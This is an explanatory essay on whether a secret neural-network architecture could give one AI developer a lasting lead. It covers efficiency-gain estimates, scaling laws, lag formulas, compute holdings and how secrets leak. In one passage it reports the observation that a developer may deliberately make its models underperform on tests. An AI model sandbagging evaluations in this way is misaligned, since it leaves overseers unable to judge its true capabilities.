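# Whether a secret architectural breakthrough could give one AI developer a durable lead

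## What an architecture is and what keeping it secret means

The architecture of an AI model is the design of its neural network, meaning which operations the network performs on its input and how those operations connect. The handful of companies that train the most capable models compete partly on design. Occasionally, someone finds a design that does the same work with much less calculation. If one company found such a design and told nobody, it could train better models than its rivals on the same budget for as long as the design stayed secret. The size and duration of its lead would depend on computing costs, how ideas spread between companies and what a company can do with a head start.

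### Language models, training and compute

The models in question are mostly language models, programs that take a stretch of text and calculate which token (a word or a fragment of one) is likely to come next. They write by repeating this step, adding each chosen token to the text.

The program contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units with a number on each connection between them. These numbers, called weights or parameters, set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training, rather than a programmer, determines their values. A computer runs the network on a very large amount of text, compares its predictions with the actual next words, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

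Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage, gives the network its general knowledge of language and facts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers.

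Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Compute matters because models become more capable fairly smoothly as it increases. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, illustrated this in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* by supposing that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, and staying on it has meant paying for more and more compute.

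### What belongs to the architecture

Most of today's leading models use the transformer, a design published from Google in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The best language-processing networks then were mostly recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one position at a time, and each step needed the result of the step before. A computer with thousands of processors could not divide up that work, because most of them would have had to wait. Information from an early word also had to survive every step in between to influence a late one.

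The transformer replaces the chain with an operation called attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of all the tokens it may look at, which yields a score for each, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The token's new representation is the average of all the values, weighted by those proportions. In the paper's notation the whole operation is one line:

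Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values arranged in tables, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into proportions. Each token can draw information directly from every other, and the computer can process all the positions at once, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. On the translation tests of the time, the new design beat the older ones and took a fraction of the computation to train.

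A second example is the mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary network uses all its weights on every token. A mixture-of-experts network splits part of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3%, are active for any one token. This design lets the model store a great deal in its weights while using only as much compute per token as a much smaller model.

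The same release helps to separate architecture from the other things that make a model good. DeepSeek built two models to nearly the same design. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters, and the larger, V4-Pro, has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters. That difference is scale. DeepSeek trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, and choosing and cleaning that text is data work. It then trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding and merged their skills into a single model, which is post-training. The software that keeps thousands of chips busy and synchronized is engineering. Each of these can improve without changes to the others, and a company may keep secrets in any of them.

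### Efficiency gain and effective compute

The usual measure of a better design is how much compute it saves. The efficiency gain, G, is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs for the same result. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by G. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this definition for all improvements in software.

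Suppose the standard architecture needs 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score on a test, and a new one needs 10²⁵. Then G is 4. If the company that owns the new architecture uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with it, its effective compute is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival with the old architecture would need four times as many chips, or the same chips for four times as long, to train an equal model.

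Amodei says developers put the whole saving into training a smarter model. With a "compute multiplier" of 2, for example, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million, but the developer still spends $10 million. So a secret breakthrough would probably appear to outsiders as an unusually good model, with no drop in the company's spending. Amodei also says that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and every once in a while one of about 10. These figures are one well-placed executive's impressions, and they cover better use of hardware as well as new designs. An architectural breakthrough here means a new design at the upper end of this range, one that reaches a given ability with several times less compute, or that reaches abilities the old design cannot reach at all. In the second case G has no finite value, because no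 amount of extra compute would let the old design catch up.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why treating G as one number is a simplification. First, the gain can change with the size of the training run. The transformer's advantage over one older recurrent design, for example, grew as researchers gave both more compute. A design that shows a modest gain in a small experiment may therefore show a large one at full scale, and a rival who tested it only at small scale could drop it too soon. Second, gains are hard to attribute, because much of the measured progress in AI software, perhaps most of it, may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. When one company's model outperforms another's for its price, architecture is only one possible explanation.

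### An idea of a few lines, and the work behind it

An architecture is an unusual company secret because the idea itself can be very small. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the US government should help companies defend themselves against industrial espionage. He said of the industry's algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He gave no example, and he had an interest in making the danger vivid.

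The published record does contain ideas of that size, though. One is the division by √d in the attention formula, which takes only a few characters to write. Without it, scores from long keys tend to become large. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so keys of length 64 typically give scores about 8 away from zero. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and the network barely responds to small changes in its weights, which leaves training almost nothing to work with. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was the cause, but they had evidence that the unscaled version did worse with long keys.

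An employee can easily remember an idea this short and take it elsewhere, and a company can hardly watch for that. It can watch for a transfer of model weights because they are so large. V4-Pro's would fill about 800 gigabytes at four bits each, the format DeepSeek uses for the expert networks that hold most of them.

An idea that is easy to state can be hard to make work in a large model. DeepSeek's use of "hyper-connections" is the best documented case. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to its input and passes the sum to the next layer. Hyper-connections widen that path into several parallel streams, four in DeepSeek's models, and let the network learn how to mix them. The rule fits on one line, and other researchers had already published it. But when DeepSeek's engineers stacked many layers, training often became numerically unstable. They fixed this by requiring that the table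 of mixing weights have no negative entries and that every row and column sum to 1. This keeps the mixing step from amplifying the signal, however many layers it passes through. The program enforces the restriction by rescaling columns and rows in turn for 20 rounds.

The design still used more memory and sent more data between chips. The engineers wrote special low-level routines and had the system recompute many intermediate results instead of storing them, which cut the extra time to 6.7% of a stage in the training pipeline. DeepSeek also had to build its own memory-management software to run the model for users, because the standard software is designed for a more uniform layout than the company's new attention scheme produces.

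Mixture-of-experts is a similar example over a longer period. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues compared their design with older ones, including a mixture-of-experts system. More than seven years later, Amodei said DeepSeek's engineers had pushed the method further than before, and he counted this among the company's real innovations.

Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for practical know-how that people have but have not written down. The DeepSeek case is imperfect evidence about it, because whatever DeepSeek wrote down is no longer tacit, and outsiders cannot tell how much its engineers left out. Still, the case gives an idea of how much work it can take to get from a one-line rule to a model that trains. A rival who obtained only the rule would have to repeat much of that work, although a strong team would do it faster, knowing that it can succeed.

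A company can hide the architecture itself, the know-how, or the fact that it has found anything. It cannot hide the architecture of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, because nobody can run the weights without knowing which operations to perform on them. A company with a secret design therefore has to keep the model on its own servers and sell access, so that customers see only its inputs and outputs. Many companies already do this, and they disclose little about how they build their models, partly to protect trade secrets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) observes that commercial interests increasingly keep algorithmic insights from being published, and adds that protecting algorithmic secrets likely gets less attention than protecting weights. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit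 that wants a halt to frontier development.

### Lead size, lead duration and the four links

A company's lead has a size and a duration. Lead size is the number of months of ordinary progress that separate the leader from the next developer. For example, DeepSeek judged from reasoning tests that V4-Pro trailed the frontier by about 3 to 6 months. Lead duration is the time until rivals close the gap.

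The size of a lead does not determine how long it lasts. A company that is six months ahead of rivals who advance at exactly its own pace keeps that modest lead indefinitely. Another company might make a discovery worth twelve months of progress, lose an engineer to a competitor, and be matched four months later.

Leads between countries and between companies are both hard to measure from outside. Barnett and Scher, who discuss the American lead over China, point out that a developer may deliberately make its models underperform on tests, and that no known test establishes the most a model can do. A company's best model may also not be on sale yet, which makes it harder to compare companies.

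For a secret architecture to give one developer a durable lead, four things have to hold:

1. One developer finds a large gain. Small ones turn up all the time, and every frontier company has some.

2. Rivals do not learn it. Diffusion, the spread of a technique or an ability from its originator to other developers, can happen through publication, theft, departing staff or clues in the model's behaviour.

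3. Rivals cannot match it by other means. A company facing a G of 4 can buy four times the compute, improve its data, train on the leader's outputs or find the same design, or an equally good one, independently.

4. The holder turns the time into something lasting. At the extreme this would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination if it chose to. An entrenched commercial position would be a much weaker version.

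If the first link holds but any later one fails, the developer has only a temporary lead. Writing about countries, Amodei saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become durable, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. Barnett and Scher, who discuss a national project, are more doubtful. They write that it could fail if, for example, its capabilities leak, compute runs short, automated research yields too little to sustain progress, or the resulting AI, however capable, does not overcome an adversary's nuclear deterrent. A private company would face the same obstacles without a state's resources, and would be subject to a government's authority.

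The links also conflict with one another. The longer the second and third hold, the more time the company has for the fourth. But to earn money from its advantage, the company has to sell access to the model, which lets rivals study it and train on its outputs. To build on the design quickly, it also has to tell more of its own staff how the design works.

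## How large an advantage a new architecture has given

The move from recurrent networks to the transformer in 2017 and 2018 is the one change of architecture that has clearly saved compute on a large scale since neural networks took over language processing in the 2010s. Google published the design, but the size of that saving is still the best available guide to what a secret design might be worth.

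### What the transformer was worth

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), estimates G at 20 to 50. It compares the training compute of translation systems of similar quality, using only the figures that Vaswani and colleagues published with their translation results. A leading older English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times less. The larger transformer matched another older system with about a fiftieth of the compute. This second figure probably overstates the transformer's advantage, because the older system was an ensemble, meaning several separately trained networks whose outputs are combined, and ensembles use a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy.

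Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the standard recurrent design before 2017) on the same web text. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The researchers compared them by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the fitted curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a G of about 77. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets gives 352, even for a transformer built in the early style.

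### A gain that grows with compute

The figures differ so much because the transformer did more than save a fixed share of the work. Researchers usually fit experiments like these with the formula

L − L₀ = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable; Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9. A and α are constants for each design, and a larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows.

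Some improvements lower A and leave α alone. If such a change cuts the compute for a given loss to a quarter, it does so at every scale, and G is 4 for a student and for Google alike. The transformer changed α. Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.093 for the transformer (with A at 86.2) and 0.067 for the LSTM (with A at 39.7). Setting the two formulas equal gives a G of roughly C^0.28 / 4,200, where C is the LSTM's compute:

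| Compute for the LSTM (FLOP) | Compute for a transformer with the same loss (FLOP) | G |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 93 |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 339 |

The gain over the LSTM grows about 3.6-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute. If the curves also held at very small scales, the LSTM would perform better below about 10¹³ FLOP.

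The lower rows deserve much less trust than the upper ones. Epoch AI notes that none of the experiments went beyond about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 2023 figure rests on an extrapolation across at least four powers of ten. Small errors in the exponents matter a great deal over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, their estimate of all algorithmic gains from 2012 to 2023 went from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might reduce the transformer's advantage. The direction of the effect seems solid, but its size at frontier scale is a guess.

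The exponents also mean that a model's error falls slowly as training compute grows. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving the error takes about 90 times the training compute under a widely used scaling law from 2022. By the same law, a G of 4 would cut the error by about a fifth.

A design with a better exponent gives the largest gain to the developer with the most chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A now stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. When A rises from 10 to 20, a developer with a T of 10 gains nothing, while one with a T of 20 doubles its capability from 200 to 400. If a secret design of this kind leaked to a company with a tenth of the compute, that company would gain less from it than the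 originator did.

The same paper also suggests another reason for the pattern. Developers were scaling up, so they may have looked for and found designs that favour large scale. If so, a developer short of chips might look for different designs and find one that helps at small scale.

### Finding a design and proving it

XLab's researchers sorted seven well-known advances into two classes. Compute-independent advances help about equally at any scale, while compute-dependent ones give most of their benefit only with a lot of compute. The researchers then added five of the seven, one at a time, to small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured how much compute each one saved as a ratio, where a value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

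| Advance | Class | Estimated G from the literature | Measured G, 50M model | Measured G, 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture-of-experts | dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (shares keys and values to save memory) | dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
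| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization (keeps the numbers in a layer in range) | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (same arithmetic, less data movement) | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Multi-query attention helps after training, when it can make a model generate text about 12 times faster. FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of floating-point operations (FLOP).

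The tests support the classification only loosely. The two compute-dependent advances went from harmful in the smaller model to roughly neutral in the larger one, without producing a gain. The three compute-independent advances lost part of their benefit, together saving a factor of 3.5 at 50 million parameters but 1.8 at 110 million. Both models are tiny, and XLab stopped each run at 50,000 steps, when full training would take about 600,000. The estimates from the literature are also rough. Part of the range for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip-hours of two companies' models, which also differed in data and hardware. Gundlach and colleagues use a gain of only 2 for the same technique.

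Even so, small tests can be very misleading. Sparse attention, for example, roughly doubled the cost of training the smaller model. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could keep researchers from ever discovering designs like it.

The original discovery can take surprisingly little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the FLOP used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the variants tested, on one machine with eight chips. By Barnett's figures, frontier models in 2025 took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 250,000 times as much.

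Barnett then asked what a legal cap on compute would have prevented. A cap at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have blocked about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard for AI training in the mid-2020s. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they only rearrange a calculation. Among the others, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5 times a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, with about 1,000 H100s to run the experiments.

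These totals leave out failed experiments and, in many cases, the later work that showed an idea still held up in a much larger model. That omission explains much of the apparent conflict between Barnett's results and XLab's. A few people with eight chips could find the transformer, and it was already many times better than its rivals at that scale, but nobody could have known from those runs how large its advantage would be at 10²² FLOP.

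Developers confirm a design for a frontier model by training successively larger versions, and each step up can bring problems like those DeepSeek had with hyper-connections. A company that commits to a secret architecture for its next model will therefore have shared it with the teams that train the model, write its low-level code and run it for customers.

Researchers disagree about how much this favours rich laboratories. Henry Josephson of XLab credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the historical gain, and concludes that access to large-scale compute is a significant research advantage (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025). Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed although few groups can now afford frontier runs. Josephson replies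 that "small" at a leading laboratory means dozens or hundreds of H100s, far beyond what independent researchers can use. Both points seem right, because a laboratory can spot a promising design without a full frontier run but needs more compute than most outsiders have.

### Yearly averages and rare jumps

Forecasts of AI progress usually assume that software improves steadily. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the best-known average rate. It found that the compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total gain of about 22,000-fold. If that gain came from a constant stream of new designs, large secret advances would be common.

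Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360 of the 22,000-fold gain, and two changes make up 88% of that factor on a logarithmic scale. They are the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text, which was worth a factor of about 3.7 at 2023 budgets. The smaller changes they tested, such as new normalization schemes and position encodings, each gave less than a factor of 2. Small gains also don't fully multiply when changes are combined. The separate gains over the LSTM multiply to a factor of 21.7, but a small model with all the changes gained only a factor of 7.9.

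In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the eight-month figure is mostly an artifact. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained bigger ones until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as the models got bigger, the usual method would count this as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed since 2018. Byrnes thinks the real gain from better core designs since 2018 is probably less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year.

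He is equally doubtful of Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, which would compound to roughly 16,000× over seven years. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, uses them less efficiently at first and then restores the old efficiency, it may count that recovery as algorithmic progress even though outsiders have already counted the extra chips.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a recent program that trains a model to match GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. This split is his own guess. He says that he wrote the piece quickly and has never trained a language model, and he cannot quantify the benefit of the techniques that let models handle long documents.

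Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now accepts that existing estimates, including his own, misread where the gains came from. Published figures run from 1.1× to 300× a year. His best guess is about 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is far above Byrnes's 30%, mostly because Ho counts better data and post-training along with architecture. Byrnes's narrower figure is the relevant one for a secret design. A tenfold architectural gain equals one year of ordinary software progress at Ho's rate, but nearly nine years of ordinary design work at Byrnes's.

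### Current bets on a successor

Several well-known researchers think another change of architecture is due, and the AI news outlet Transformer surveyed them in 2026 (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has started AMI Labs to build on a design that predicts a compressed summary of what comes next instead of each word or pixel. Other start-ups are working on systems that learn mainly by trial and error, and at least one will not say what it is doing. The article found little hard evidence that scaling up transformers is about to stop working.

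BDH-CQ, from the AI company Pathway, is a useful example because its developers have published a result but withheld the method. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few before-and-after examples of a rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. BDH-CQ reads the examples one by one, updating an internal memory. It then reworks its draft answer inside the network for a set number of rounds and outputs only the finished grid. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text, which uses compute for every token.

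BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters, solved 29.5% of the 400 public puzzles within two attempts, at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, scored 34.2% at 57 times the cost, or about 11 times after OpenAI cut its prices. The comparison favors Pathway because it compares the company's own hardware cost with the price OpenAI charges customers. Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* (2026) also acknowledges that BDH-CQ is specialized for this kind of puzzle, while its commercial competitors are general-purpose systems.

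BDH-CQ's score is low. According to TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT*, the strongest general models reach 97% to 98% on ARC-AGI-1, at around $0.50 to $0.60 per task. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that an earlier model with only 7 million parameters reached 45%. Models like this one train on the worked examples of the test puzzles, which can cost more than a dollar per puzzle. BDH-CQ skips that step.

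The published evidence doesn't show whether the saving survives at scale, as it would need to in a successor to the transformer. Engdahl and colleagues write that early experiments show transformer-like scaling from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but they give no data, and they keep the exact update rules and training recipe proprietary. The paper describes its audit as independent, although the auditors are co-authors. They reproduced the score without access to the model's weights, which confirms the result but doesn't explain why the model works. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, also replicated the result. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the model is just an efficient puzzle-solver or the first sign of a better general design.

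### The chance of a jump at one developer

Large jumps in algorithms are uncommon elsewhere too. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 survey of algorithms for chess, go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, in which she found rapid but mostly incremental gains that formed a fairly smooth curve. Progress in language modelling looks more uneven, with one transformer-sized change in about fourteen years. That rate would imply a chance of perhaps 5% to 10% each year that someone finds another, though a single event is weak evidence for a rate. The chance for any particular company is a fraction of that. Twofold or threefold gains, like the lower estimates for mixture-of-experts, have come more often, and a leading laboratory could plausibly hold one or two of those at any time.

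The historical rate may underestimate the advantage a new architecture could give. Barnett's list and Gundlach's experiments cover only published techniques, so they would leave out any jump that a company had kept secret. More money is now going into alternatives to the transformer, and AI systems are taking over some of the research. On the other hand, the transformer replaced a design that few people had tried to scale. Its successor will have to beat a design that has been tuned for nine years, on chips that manufacturers have increasingly built with transformers in mind.

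The transformer was trained on eight chips, which suggests that a small company could still find such a design. To show that it works at frontier scale, the company would need to raise money or borrow compute, and investors and partners would want to see results first. Pathway, for example, has already published its scores and is looking for partners. A rich laboratory can run the same tests on its own chips and keep the results secret. It also has the most to gain if the improvement grows with compute.

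## How an efficiency gain translates into months of lead

How many months of lead a gain of G provides depends on how fast everyone else is improving. A rival without the secret design still buys more chips and improves its software every year, so its old design eventually reaches the level that the new one reached earlier. The lead is how long the rival takes to catch up. The simple model below does not come from a published source. It shows which quantities matter, but its outputs are only as reliable as its inputs.

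### The lag formula

Suppose every developer starts with the same effective compute, E, and that this grows by a factor of g each year. After t years a rival has E × g^t, while the holder of the secret has G times as much. The rival needs a further L years to get to where the holder is at time t:

E × g^(t + L) = G × E × g^t

E and g^t cancel, which leaves g^L = G, or

L = ln(G) / ln(g)

A reasonable value for g is 15, because training compute grows about 5× a year and software improves about 3×. The natural logarithm of 15 is 2.71 and that of 3 is 1.10, so a threefold gain gives a lead of 0.41 years, or about 5 months. Each factor of ten adds about 10 months, so a hundredfold gain gives about 20. The twofold gains that Amodei says companies sometimes find give 3 months, and the more routine 1.2× gains he mentions give less than one.

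The lead lasts as long as the secret holds, and its size, which G determines, stays constant over that time because t has dropped out of the formula.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, reach a similar result for efficiency improvements that all developers share. Small developers can then train models that only large ones could train before, but large developers can also train better models, so the bigger spender stays ahead. Keeping a more efficient design secret gives a developer the same kind of advantage as spending more.

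A lead that stays constant in months can still become less valuable. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, ten times the effective compute cuts a model's error rate by about 30%, whatever the starting point. With that advantage, the leader's model fails on 7% of tasks when the rival's fails on 10%. Some years later the figures might be 0.07% and 0.1%, and a customer who only needs the task done would hardly notice the difference. Pilz and colleagues point out that a slight edge can still be very profitable where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in trading or litigation.

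### How fast effective compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year. Across that interval, the lead from a tenfold efficiency gain changes only from 11 months to a little under 10. Epoch AI finds a similar growth rate, 4.4× a year, for notable AI models of all kinds since 2010.

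Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs, and their costs have risen about 3.5× a year. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4× a year and estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. At that rate, frontier runs would reach nine months around 2027.

The supply of chips also limits how fast leading companies can add compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total AI compute grew about threefold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) works through a case in which the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would hold about 80% within five years, after which they could grow only as fast as the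 chip industry. The total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5× a year.

The software factor is even less certain, as the wide range of published estimates shows. The table gives the lead in months for several combinations.

| Compute growth per year | Software growth per year | g | G = 3 | G = 10 | G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 5× | 10× (Ho's best guess) | 50 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
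| 5× | 50× (top of Ho's interval) | 250 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 5× | 1.3× (Byrnes, core design only) | 6.5 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| 2.5× (chip supply) | 3× | 7.5 | 7 | 14 | 27 |

When ordinary progress is faster, a secret gives fewer months of lead because rivals match the gain sooner. A chip shortage would lengthen the lead of any company with a better design. The Byrnes row probably overstates the lead because it leaves out rivals' continued improvements in data and post-training. Even so, a tenfold gain gives a lead of at most about 15 months in all of these combinations.

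### Rivals with more chips

If a rival has k times the holder's compute, its advantage in chips offsets part of the gain. The holder's effective compute is then only G/k times the rival's, and the formula becomes

L = ln(G/k) / ln(g)

With G at 10, the lead falls from 10 months to about 5 when k is 3 and disappears when k is 10. If k is above 10, the rival is ahead despite the secret.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an idea of realistic values. It estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of H100 chips:

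| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median estimate) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

If SpaceXAI found a tenfold gain, it would be 5 to 6 months ahead of OpenAI. If OpenAI found the same design, it would be nearly 15 months ahead of SpaceXAI but only about 11 months ahead of the next developer, Google DeepMind. A threefold gain at SpaceXAI would put it about a week ahead of OpenAI. These figures are illustrations, because the estimates are loose (DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million) and the companies' existing software is not equally good.

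The ratios also change. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If that difference persisted, OpenAI would lose a little over a month of any lead a secret gave it over Anthropic each year, even if the secret never leaked.

Total compute also understates what a rival could do in an emergency. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and most of a developer's research compute tends to go to experiments rather than final training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI thinks a run with about 100 times GPT-4's compute would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he calls "pretty irresponsible". A company that had just fallen far behind a competitor might do it anyway. Doubling the compute in its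 next run would win back about 3 months.

Companies with far less compute have a harder time catching up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold efficiency gain at either company would not be enough to catch Anthropic. Obtaining a secret design that gives a tenfold gain from Anthropic would not close the gap either, because Anthropic would have the same design and still have more compute. At g = 15, a tenfold difference in compute alone is a lag of 10 months.

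### Gains that grow with scale

The formula treats G as fixed, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, measured against an LSTM, a series of ever larger transformers appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year without any new invention. If a secret design's advantage grew at the same rate, its holder's lead would grow by ln(1.63)/ln(15) years, or slightly more than 2 months, each year. A lead that began at 10 months would reach about 14 months after two years of secrecy. In this case, the size of the lead would depend partly on how long the secret lasted.

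An efficiency gain that grows with compute helps a small discoverer less. Suppose a design gives a 10× gain at the largest company's compute and follows the LSTM-to-transformer pattern. A developer with a third of that compute would get a G of about 7, and its lead over the largest company would be closer to 4 months than 5. Both adjustments rest on the extrapolated LSTM curves, and most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a roughly constant gain at every scale, as the basic formula assumes.

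### How long the secret lasts

Duration needs a different kind of model. Suppose each route by which a rival could obtain the design has a constant yearly rate, r. If a route with a rate of 0.5 were the only one, the secret would last two years on average, and the chance that it survived t years would be e^(−0.5t). With several independent routes, the secret survives only if it survives all of them, so the chances multiply:

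e^(−r₁t) × e^(−r₂t) × … = e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + …)t)

The rates therefore add up. Those in the next table are inventions, chosen only to show how the sum works.

| Route | Invented rate per year | Average wait if it were the only route | Chance that it is the first to give the design away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | 0.6 | 20 months | 35% |
| Staff who change employers | 0.5 | 2 years | 29% |
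| Leaks and theft | 0.3 | 3 years 4 months | 18% |
| Inference from the model's behaviour | 0.2 | 5 years | 12% |
| Publication | 0.1 | 10 years | 6% |
| All routes | 1.7 | 7 months | |

Together, the routes end the secret after 7 months on average, though none looks very threatening alone. The chance that it lasts a full year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. Even if a company closed one route by stopping all leaks and theft, the average would rise only to between 8 and 9 months. Distillation has no row in the table because it copies a model's abilities without revealing the design. It shrinks the lead while the design is still secret, much as a larger k does.

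A rival that learns the design still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* allows "(say) three months" for a new run, and leaked figures suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Adding three months brings the average lead to about 10 months and the chance that it lasts a year to 28%. If runs lengthen to nine months, the average lead becomes 16 months and the chance that it lasts a year rises to 65%. Neither estimate includes time for the rival to make the design work at scale, as DeepSeek had to do with hyper-connections.

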